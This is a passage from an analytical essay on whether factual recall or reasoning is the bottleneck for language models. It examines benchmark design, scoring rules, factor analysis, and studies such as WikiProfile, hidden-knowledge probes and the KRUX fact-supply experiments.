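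Gaining knowledge would raise both models' scores more than hallucinating less, but this is true of any model. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H written as fractions, halving the share of questions not answered correctly adds 100 · (1 + H)(1 − A)/2 points, and halving the hallucination rate adds 100 · H(1 − A)/2. The first gain is always larger because learning a fact adds a point and also removes the chance of a wrong guess. Raising the penalty for wrong answers narrows the relative gap but never reverses it. The size of H is still informative, because better abstention would raise Fable 5.1's score considerably and Carbon's almost not at all. Two high-scoring models can therefore have different weaknesses even on one factual test.

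Progress on the original questions shows the same split. The best net score rose by about 38 points in the nine months from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5. About 9 of those points came from fewer wrong answers and 29 from more right ones, so factual recall has improved despite whatever limits it.

### The designers choose the difficulty

A model may score lower on a factual test than on a reasoning test only because the factual questions are harder. AA-Omniscience is intended to contain questions that only an expert could answer, and version 1.1 dropped the easy ones after models began to answer too many of them. Most models scored lower on that version as a result, although the models themselves had not changed.

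Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is an extreme example of selecting questions that models get wrong. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes how the organizers fed each submitted question to several models and rejected any that the models could answer. This left about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions for human review. At launch, the best model tested scored 8.3%.

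Removing every question that a model answers correctly hides the difference between its factual and reasoning scores. Suppose a model can answer 90% of the factual questions that experts submit and 60% of the reasoning questions. After the organizers remove the ones it got right, it scores zero on both kinds, so its scores no longer show that it was weaker at reasoning.

Evaluators also remove easy problems from reasoning tests. The second version of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them in its general index of model ability because it dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the harder subset, so a reader's impression of its physics reasoning depends on which score they see.

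Factual tests can saturate too. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis dropped the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro from its index, along with a set of competition mathematics problems and a set of competition coding tasks. Scale Labs, whose parent company built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, says frontier models match or exceed human performance on the older MMLU, another broad test of knowledge. Someone comparing MMLU with Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026 could have used the same style of argument to conclude that reasoning was the bottleneck. Live Science presents Humanity's Last Exam as a test of the limits of AI reasoning, and the best score on it was then 48.4%.

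### Different scales and mixed contents

Accuracy and the net score also use different scales. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means the model got nothing right, while the net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that answers no questions scores 0. Rescaling a net score of 54 to the range from 0 to 100 gives 77, but a model that answers no questions would then score 50.

It is fairer to score both kinds of test by the same rule, such as AA-Omniscience's, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If the model that scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam answered all the other questions incorrectly, its net score would be 48.4 − 51.6, or about −3. By that measure, the exam results would have looked at least as bad as those on the factual test did at the time. Similarly, 97% accuracy on a mathematics test would become a net score of 94 if the remaining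 answers were wrong. A gap would remain between Carbon and a saturated mathematics test, at about 59% against 97% accuracy, but the choice of questions alone can produce that gap.

The labels "factual" and "reasoning" are also loose. Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology, which requires remembering a few family ties. Another question, about the relationship between forces when a block slides along a rail with a rod attached, requires a derivation from remembered laws of mechanics. Scale Labs describes the exam as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, so a low score does not show which the model lacked. Some factual questions also require a little reasoning. Jackson and colleagues give the example of how many arteries cross the pelvic brim into the lesser pelvis in adult males. A model may recall the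 number, or it may list the arteries and count them.

A newer edition of the exam, HLE-Diamond, is better suited to the comparison. It contains 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, selected from a cleaned set, and Artificial Analysis scores each half separately. Both halves use the same instruction and grader, and neither allows tools, so those conditions cannot explain a gap between the scores. The choice of questions still could, since the two halves may not be equally hard.

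### What the test allows

Factual and reasoning benchmarks are rarely run under equal conditions. Models taking CritPt can write and run programs, which protects them from calculation errors, while models taking AA-Omniscience cannot look anything up. Models therefore have the main aid to reasoning on one test but lack the main aid to recall on the other. Withholding search suits a benchmark meant to measure parametric knowledge, but it makes the comparison of little use to someone whose model has both a search engine and a code interpreter.

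Even the same tasks can give different scores when they are run differently. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has two implementations that use the same 100 tasks. Surge AI, which created the test, sends models the original PDF files, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text, plus page images for models that accept them. The two also use different models as judges. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, even though the tasks involve the same facts and inferences.

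HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images. A model without image input must answer these from the text alone, so it may lose up to 27 points for reasons unrelated to truthfulness or reasoning. Some leaderboard entries also cover more than one model. The entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the safeguards that send a question to the fallback can affect the result.

Errors in the answer key lower a model's score more when wrong answers are penalized. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer reaches 95% accuracy, but its net score is only 90 because each answer marked wrong also subtracts a point. The corrections in AA-Omniscience v1.1 and HLE-Diamond show that this is a practical concern for both.

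Near-perfect scores depend on the scoring rule too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four related variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Part of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families in which a model could succeed and the share in which it did so consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A benchmark that reports single attempts can therefore look solved while models are still unreliable on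 it.

Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers in their study were on visual perception tasks, where additional thinking helped much less than on text and symbols. These errors don't fit well as failures of either factual knowledge or reasoning, because a model that miscounts the mugs in an image isn't missing a fact about mugs and may do arithmetic perfectly.

The choice of tests can even reverse an overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put Astra at 61 on version 4.1.1 of its general Intelligence Index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Version 5 uses different tests, and the comparison in Tom's Hardware puts Astra at 57 and Fable 5.1 at 49 on that version. Most of the change must come from the tests, since the models' names and settings are the same in both comparisons. Any claim about what limits a model "in general" also depends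 on the mix of tests used.

### Which scores rise together

Comparing many models on the same tests avoids some of these problems. If every model answers the same questions under the same conditions, a harder test lowers all the scores but doesn't necessarily change their order. Researchers can then check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on another.

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience tends to rise with model size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launch post reports that larger models generally had more stored knowledge, and that two large models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, led the open models on accuracy. This fits the idea that more weights can hold more facts. But larger models are also usually trained on more data, so the pattern can't show how much of the gain comes from size and how much from the extra data.

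The hallucination rate does not follow size in the same way. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, with an accuracy of only 16%. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%. It therefore answered at most one question in a hundred wrongly. Since a model that small can hardly know most of what experts know, it presumably abstained on nearly everything else. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

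General ability doesn't reliably predict the net score either. Jackson and colleagues compared the net score with the Intelligence Index and found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they hallucinated so often. Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite. These are individual cases picked from 36 models, so they show that the link is loose but don't measure its strength.

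OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Greater caution alone could have lowered the hallucination rate, but it would not have raised accuracy. Guessing fell by almost half without any gain in measured general ability, so the two are unlikely to be a single trait.

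Later versions of the index include AA-Omniscience, which makes the relationship harder to interpret. Some of the correlation between the factual test and this measure of general ability is now built in. In version 5, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. A model that abstained on every factual question would therefore gain 5 index points.

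### One general factor

Factor analysis condenses many such correlations into a few underlying quantities. The simplest version assumes that each model has a single general ability g. After rescaling every test to the same mean and spread, it writes a model's score on test b as

score on b = λ_b · g + e_b

Here λ_b, the loading, measures how closely the test follows general ability, and e_b is the part of the score specific to that test and model. If the e_b terms are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, a factual test and a reasoning test that both have a loading of 0.9 will correlate at 0.81. An analyst can therefore infer a strong general factor from high correlations among all the tests. If some scores vary independently of the others, as the hallucination rate does, the analyst needs at least one more factor to describe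 them.

Differences in developers' budgets can explain a strong general factor, g. Developers with more money train larger models on more text and also spend more on reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. Their models then know more and reason better, even if neither improvement causes the other. The factor g reflects the correlation between these investments, not a part of the model that an engineer could repair.

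Saturation also weakens the method. Once the leading models all score between 96% and 98% on a test, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, so the correlation between these scores and those on any other test shrinks towards zero. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that the best models' reasoning has become independent of their knowledge.

A very high correlation can also leave the causes of failure unclear. Artificial Analysis reports that net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 correlate at 0.991 across 86 models. The public questions are evidently a good stand-in for the private ones, but the correlation would be just as high whether every failure was one of encoding or of recall.

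### The same correlation with either bottleneck

Factor analysis describes differences between models, whereas the bottleneck concerns what would change within one model. The success formula shows how the two can differ. Suppose three hypothetical models never refuse and differ only in r, the chance of getting a fact right, and s, the chance of getting a reasoning step right. A factual test asks for single facts, so the score is r. A reasoning test supplies the facts and requires 20 correct steps, so the score is s²⁰.

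| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of one fact, r | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy per step, s | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Factual test | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Reasoning test | 54% | 67% | 82% |
| Task with 4 facts and 5 steps: cost of recall | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Task with 4 facts and 5 steps: cost of reasoning | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Task with 1 fact and 30 steps: cost of recall | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
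| Task with 1 fact and 30 steps: cost of reasoning | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The two tests correlate at 0.97, and a single factor describes the three models almost perfectly. Recall limits all three models on the task with four facts, while reasoning limits them on the task with 30 steps. The correlation is the same for both tasks because it is calculated only from the test scores.

A higher score on the factual test does not mean that recall limits a model less. Every model in the table scores higher on that test than on the reasoning test, yet recall errors lower each model's performance on the first task several times as much as reasoning errors do. Someone who ranked the two weaknesses by test score would advise all three developers to work on reasoning, including those whose users mostly bring problems with four facts and five steps.

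## Tests of what a model has stored and what it can recall

Scores on factual tests and the r in the success formula both combine failures of encoding with failures of recall. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate the two. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each, and kept 2,150 facts after filtering. They put the questions to 13 models, with thinking on and off, and collected eight responses to each question in each setting, or about 4.5 million in all.

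### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions about this fact test encoding. The first gives the model the Wikipedia text that precedes Paterson's name and has the model continue it. The second gives the same passage but ends with a question instead of an unfinished sentence, because models trained to answer questions sometimes continue a text without stating the fact. The passages are typically about 100 words long and do not contain the answer.

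Four more questions test the model's knowledge without showing it the passage. Two direct questions ask for the name that comes later in the article, here Paterson, and two reverse questions ask for the earlier one, Love and Money. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other uses everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

A grader model marks the responses. If c of them are right and i are wrong, the question's grade is

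g = c / (c + i)

Responses that are only partly right, or that the grader cannot judge, do not count. The two definitions are then:

encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage

known: g > 0.5 on all four questions without the passage

A model passes a question if at least five of its eight answers are right. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding with thinking turned off, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it has not stored. They test knowledge with thinking both on and off.

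### One gig, five profiles

The combined results place each fact in one of five profiles. For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model cannot name the club even when given the article's text, and cannot answer the four questions with or without thinking, the fact's profile is encoding failure.

Now suppose the model completes the article's sentence correctly. If it also answers all four questions without thinking, the profile is direct recall. If it fails at least one without thinking but answers all four with thinking, perhaps after generating details of the band's early days in Manchester, the profile is recall with thinking. If it still fails at least one with thinking, such as the question of who first played at the Boardwalk, the profile is recall failure.

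The fifth profile, inference without encoding, describes a model that cannot complete the sentence but answers the questions after thinking. It might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. This is close to an educated guess, and Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on such inference may encourage hallucination.

### What the models had stored

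The table gives the share of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
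| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. But without thinking, GPT-5 could not recall 34% of all the facts and Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26%, even though they had encoded these facts. (The paper gives this range as 25–33% in its introduction and 26–34% in its results.) Thinking recovered more than half of these facts in both models, compared with a range of 40–65% across models trained to think. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not encoding, is now the bottleneck for factual accuracy in frontier models.

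Recall is the bottleneck even for a small model like Gemma 3 4B, at least under this strict definition of knowing, although the model had about twice as many encoding failures as recall failures. If it could recall everything it had encoded, it would know another 29 facts in every hundred. If it encoded everything but still recalled only a third of what it had encoded, as it does now with thinking, it would gain 18 or 19.

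The share of encoded facts that Gemma 3 models knew without thinking rose from about 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest, which is a large improvement in recall. Recall failures also rose, from 13% to 32% of all facts, but the largest model had encoded five times as many facts, so there were far more facts that it could fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues also say that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. Size may not be the only cause of the improvement, but these figures give no reason to think that scaling leaves recall unchanged.

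### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, with page views serving as a rough measure of how well known a fact is. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Many researchers had attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity to store them, which still seems right for the smaller Gemma models, whose encoding gaps are much larger.

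Models also have trouble with reverse questions. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described a "reversal curse": a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking cut this gap from 9 points to 2. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

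The gap disappeared in multiple-choice form, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a model that sees Oasis among the options could also find the answer by checking whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, which only requires the forward link. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the models have enough information to pick the right answer, but not that they have stored the reverse link. If that link is missing, changes to pretraining may be needed after all.

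### How much the definitions contribute

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. This asymmetry would produce a gap between encoded and known facts even if all the questions were equally hard. If a model passed each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while real knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. That is reasonable, but a user normally asks one question, in one direction.

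The published figures allow a rough correction for GPT-5. Without thinking, it fails the four-question standard on about 35% of the facts it has encoded, but only 17% if answering the two direct questions is enough. That 17% is about 16% of all facts, still more than the 5% it has not encoded. With thinking, failures on the direct questions drop to about 5% of all facts, roughly the same as the share it never encoded. The case for recall as the main bottleneck is therefore strong for answers without thinking and for reverse questions, but weak for direct questions when the model thinks first.

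The passage may also help the model guess. The one about Love and Money gives the year and city in which the band formed and names its other three members. A model that associates those musicians with Paterson could supply his name without having stored this particular fact. The selection process was meant to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B completed so few facts that most passages can't have been enough for it to guess the answer. A larger model might still make better use of the same clues.

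The choice of Wikipedia matters more for how far the result applies. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data, and its better-known facts also appear on many other sites. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored so that they could measure encoding even in small models. The encoding rate of 95–98% is therefore not an estimate for facts in general, and we can't use it to infer how many of the expert questions that GPT-5 missed on AA-Omniscience concerned facts it had stored. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to other sources.

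Their robustness checks mostly concern other choices. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, and over 10% of facts were still known only with thinking. Counting partly correct answers differently barely changed the profiles. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the original Gemini grader on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, so the original is unlikely to have favoured Gemini models by much. Reverse questions remained harder when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded.

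They also compared the article's wording with everyday language in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, so neither wording is harder on average. A model could still answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under the other for many facts, and each such case would count as a failure to know the fact.

### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking helps a model name the club where Oasis first played, which is surprising because the question takes no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the model's eight answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact stored in its weights.

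Models trained to think gave the right answer more reliably across the eight responses, which more varied answers would not explain. The Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. The possibility that thinking helps models infer facts rather than recall them is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts. This fits recall better than inference, but a model that has not encoded a fact has probably not encoded the related facts either, so it would have less to infer from.

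Gekhman and colleagues tested the process more directly in *Thinking to Recall*. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think" helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation before it answers, even if the words mean nothing. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy peaked at about 2,000 tokens (the fragments in which models process text) of repeated text, then declined, and never reached the level achieved with real thinking.

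Much of the remaining improvement comes from the content of the thinking. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and supplied the list to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement in the chance of getting at least one right answer in repeated attempts. Recalling related facts seems to make the target easier to recall, much as one memory can prompt another in people. But the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list, so some of the gain may come from the model seeing it there.

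*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall knowledge as well as they can. Their recall improves when they are explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or coding.

Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they scored 16 open models on 24 benchmarks. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised reasoning scores for 14 of them but knowledge scores for only nine, and the median change in knowledge scores was close to zero. These results are consistent with WikiProfile's. The knowledge benchmarks were all multiple-choice, so the models had to recognise the right answer rather than recall it. The study also mostly tested prompting, which did little for the Gemma models on WikiProfile too.

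### Answers a model can rank but does not give

WikiProfile infers what a model has stored from what the model writes. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes as it writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used these numbers to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model represents internally but does not express.

They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

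K = share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score

Suppose a question has two right answers, "the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk club", and three wrong ones. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If a method scores the right answer higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along. Hidden knowledge exists when an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

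The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer was correct. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with external scores. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

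For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The model's failure to produce correct answers also limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's default answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40% improvement would be possible if the correct answers were among the samples.

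These results support the idea that models fail to recall facts they have stored, but ranking an answer is easier than producing it. The correct answer is among those the probe ranks, as on a multiple-choice test. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, so it may detect general signs that an answer is plausible as well as the fact itself. Some of the perfect rankings could be luck, because a random order puts the right answer above n wrong ones 1 in n + 1 times, which is about 1% of the time with 100 different wrong answers and 9% with ten.

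Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge and the recall failures they observed may be the same phenomenon, since the right context might get a model to state a fact that otherwise shows up only in its hidden states. The two studies used different models and facts, so comparing them does not test this. The hidden-knowledge study also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which probably have more trouble recalling facts than frontier models do.

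### Following a task through the layers

If recall and reasoning left different traces inside a model, researchers could use them to tell which one a task needs. Wang and colleagues looked for such traces using 24 benchmarks, eight of which they labelled as mainly about knowledge and 16 as mainly about reasoning. They took internal measurements from fewer models than they scored on the benchmarks. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on the questions from all 24 benchmarks, and analysed it and two other models more closely on four of those benchmarks.

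Their first measure is attention entropy. At each layer, a model combines information from earlier positions in the text and gives each position j a weight pⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

It is zero if all the weight falls on one position and about 4.6 if the weight is spread evenly over 100 positions. The second measure, activation sparsity, is the share of numbers in a layer's output that are within 0.01 of zero.

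Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly in lower-layer sparsity, whether or not Wang and colleagues added the same ending, "Answer:", to every question. Much of the apparently orderly variation between individual benchmarks came from how the questions ended. With the shared ending, the differences between benchmarks shrank and the benchmarks' order changed considerably.

A clearer difference appeared when the researchers trained probes to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question before the model had answered. On SciQ and BioMixQA, two science benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, the probes became more accurate through the middle and later layers. On two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA, probes for two of the three models were about as accurate as always choosing the most common option. The probe for the third model, Qwen, beat that baseline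 by 69 points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA and 18 on LogiQA. The contrast between the two kinds of benchmark therefore depends heavily on SciQ. Averaged over the three models, it persisted when the researchers used the same prompt for both kinds.

One explanation is that a model can retrieve a fact before it starts writing but needs to write out its steps to solve a problem. The answer options may also contribute. Wrong options on the reasoning benchmarks are often near misses worded like the right answer, which may be why Wang and colleagues found that the models represented right and wrong answers more similarly there. Qwen's attention entropy tended to fluctuate more when it wrote wrong answers, both on SciQ and on the reasoning benchmarks MathQA and LogiQA. That might help to detect errors, but it does not show whether a missing fact or a faulty inference caused them.

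Wang and colleagues make no causal claim because they only observed the models' internal states. To test for a cause, they would have had to intervene, for example by disabling a layer or copying its activations from a run with a right answer into a run with a wrong one. If the wrong answer then became right, the copied activations would have caused the change. Without such a test, a pattern that accompanies recall could come from the prompt or the answer options and play no part in producing the answer.

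## Experiments that supply the missing facts

Changing a model's prompt is also an intervention, and it is easier than changing the model's activations. If the prompt contains the facts that a question needs, it no longer matters whether the model failed to store them or failed to recall them. In the success formula, this sets r to 1 and leaves sⁿ. If the model now gets a question right that it had got wrong, it had lacked the facts, while a question it still gets wrong suggests a reasoning failure.

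It is hard to supply the facts without also supplying the solution. For example, a prompt stating that two moles of potassium chlorate yield three moles of oxygen also suggests working in moles. Li and colleagues tried to control for this in KRUX, an experiment on scientific questions.

### Extracting the facts

DeepSeek-R1 first thinks at length and answers a question. Li and colleagues then give the thinking, without the question, to an extractor, which is usually also R1. The extractor lists every statement that would hold beyond this one question, such as a definition, mechanism or relationship. Li and colleagues call these statements knowledge ingredients. A smaller model then receives the list followed by the original question. Because the order of the facts can affect the answer, the researchers average over five random orders.

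One GPQA question describes a therapy in which a synthetic molecule called a Morpholino makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene's RNA. The task is to identify which of four structures the therapy does not involve. R1's thinking yielded nine statements, including that Morpholinos bind to complementary RNA and that blocking a splice site can cause a cell to skip the section next to it.

The smaller models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of both on R1's written reasoning, using about 462,000 mathematics problems, about 512,000 science and engineering questions, or both sets. They trained the copies of each model by the same method, so they could attribute differences between those copies to the data. The mathematics set matters most for the argument because training on it teaches long reasoning without teaching science.

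### Two changes to one model

The table shows Qwen's accuracy on GPQA before and after training on both sets. In the baseline condition, the model received facts extracted from its own reasoning.

| Qwen on GPQA | Its own facts | R1's facts | Gain from R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 34.2% | 47.2% | 13.0 |
| After reasoning training | 40.8% | 54.5% | 13.7 |
| Gain from training | 6.6 | 7.3 | |

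Supplying R1's facts adds about 13 points, reasoning training adds about 7, and doing both adds about 20, so the gains are roughly additive. Qwen without reasoning training, when given R1's facts, also beat every reasoning-trained version that relied on its own knowledge, the best of which scored 41.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge from the weights is a critical bottleneck in scientific reasoning.

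On MMLU-Pro, the gains from R1's facts and from training overlap. Qwen scored 59.0% at baseline, 68.9% with R1's facts, 65.7% after training and 71.6% with both. The separate gains sum to 16.5 points, but the combined gain was only 12.6, possibly because training had already helped Qwen recall some of the facts that R1 supplied.

However, the choice of extractor matters. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment using two other models, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, to extract the facts from the same kind of reasoning. The next table compares the gains in percentage points, with training on both sets in every case.

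| Model and test | Extractor | Facts alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 13.0 | 6.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen, GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, GPQA | Qwen3-30B | 8.5 | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-30B | 4.6 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Llama, GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 12.8 | 16.1 | 25.0 |

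The overlap on MMLU-Pro disappears when Qwen3 is the extractor, and an overlap appears on GPQA when Gemini is. The GPQA set has only 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and the experiment can't show whether the two gains add or overlap.

The advantage of facts over training is also less stable than it appears in the first table. It shrinks from about 6 points to less than 1 when Qwen3 extracts the facts, and on MMLU-Pro, Llama gained more from training than from facts. Still, R1's facts raised accuracy in all 48 combinations of model, test and extractor that Li and colleagues report, by 4.6 to 17.6 points.

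### Facts the model already had

KRUX alone can't show whether the smaller model lacked R1's facts or had stored them but failed to use them. Li and colleagues examined this with the copies trained only on mathematics. These copies did better than the originals on science questions, which could mean that training had added knowledge or made existing knowledge easier to reach.

They first extracted facts from the mathematics-trained model's reasoning and turned each into a multiple-choice question. Untrained Qwen answered 72.3% of the questions based on GPQA correctly, and the trained copy answered 73.0%. On the questions based on MMLU-Pro, the untrained model scored 82.5% and the trained copy 81.5%. Training had therefore taught the model few, if any, of these facts.

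Li and colleagues next put the trained copy's facts in the untrained model's prompt. This raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 63.7%, from 59.0% with its own facts. Mathematics training had raised accuracy to 66.9%, so the trained copy's facts account for more than half of that gain, even though the untrained model could usually recognise them. The researchers infer that reasoning training helps a model recall relevant knowledge it already has.

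This fits the evidence that thinking improves recall, but the quiz is not conclusive. Untrained Qwen got more than a quarter of the GPQA-based questions wrong, and the facts it failed to recognise may be the ones that helped. The quiz also tested recognition rather than recall. A model that reasons better may also mention more useful conclusions as well as more facts, which leads to the main objection to KRUX.

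### What the list gives away

Li and colleagues inspected the facts extracted from 300 samples of reasoning and found none that mentioned an answer option or revealed the final answer. But one of their printed examples comes very close to revealing it. The Morpholino question is which of four structures is not involved, and one option is R-loops. The list from Qwen's own reasoning includes the statement that using a Morpholino to skip an exon does not involve R-loops. R1's list is less direct, because it describes R-loops as "not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing" but describes another option, the polyA tail, in much the same way.

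A second check gave models the facts extracted from their own reasoning. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA barely changed, from 35.3% with the question alone to 34.2%, so the extractor was not adding useful knowledge of its own. But this check can't rule out that R1's conclusions leaked into the facts extracted from its reasoning, because a model given its own conclusions will tend to repeat them and score the same, while a weaker model given R1's conclusions may score higher.

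The third check mixed each question's facts with facts from five other MMLU-Pro questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. Li and colleagues argue that mixing the facts would have made hints about one question's solution much less useful, so the remaining gains reflect general knowledge. But the original facts were still in the prompt, and any that gave away the answer would still help if the model noticed them. Lee and colleagues' control is stricter because it inserted only hints from unrelated problems.

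The gains may have fallen because the added facts distracted the models. But a short list of relevant facts also shows which parts of a subject are important, and working that out is often the hardest step in a scientific problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that key facts may narrow the search for a solution even if the model already knew them.

### The failures that remain

Even with reasoning training and R1's facts, Qwen answered 45.5% of the GPQA questions incorrectly. Without the training, R1's facts removed only about a fifth of its failures. The experiment's design suggests that the remaining failures stem from reasoning, which is in tension with the conclusion that knowledge is the critical bottleneck.

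The success formula makes the comparison more exact. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if a model works out a share w of the answers and guesses the rest,
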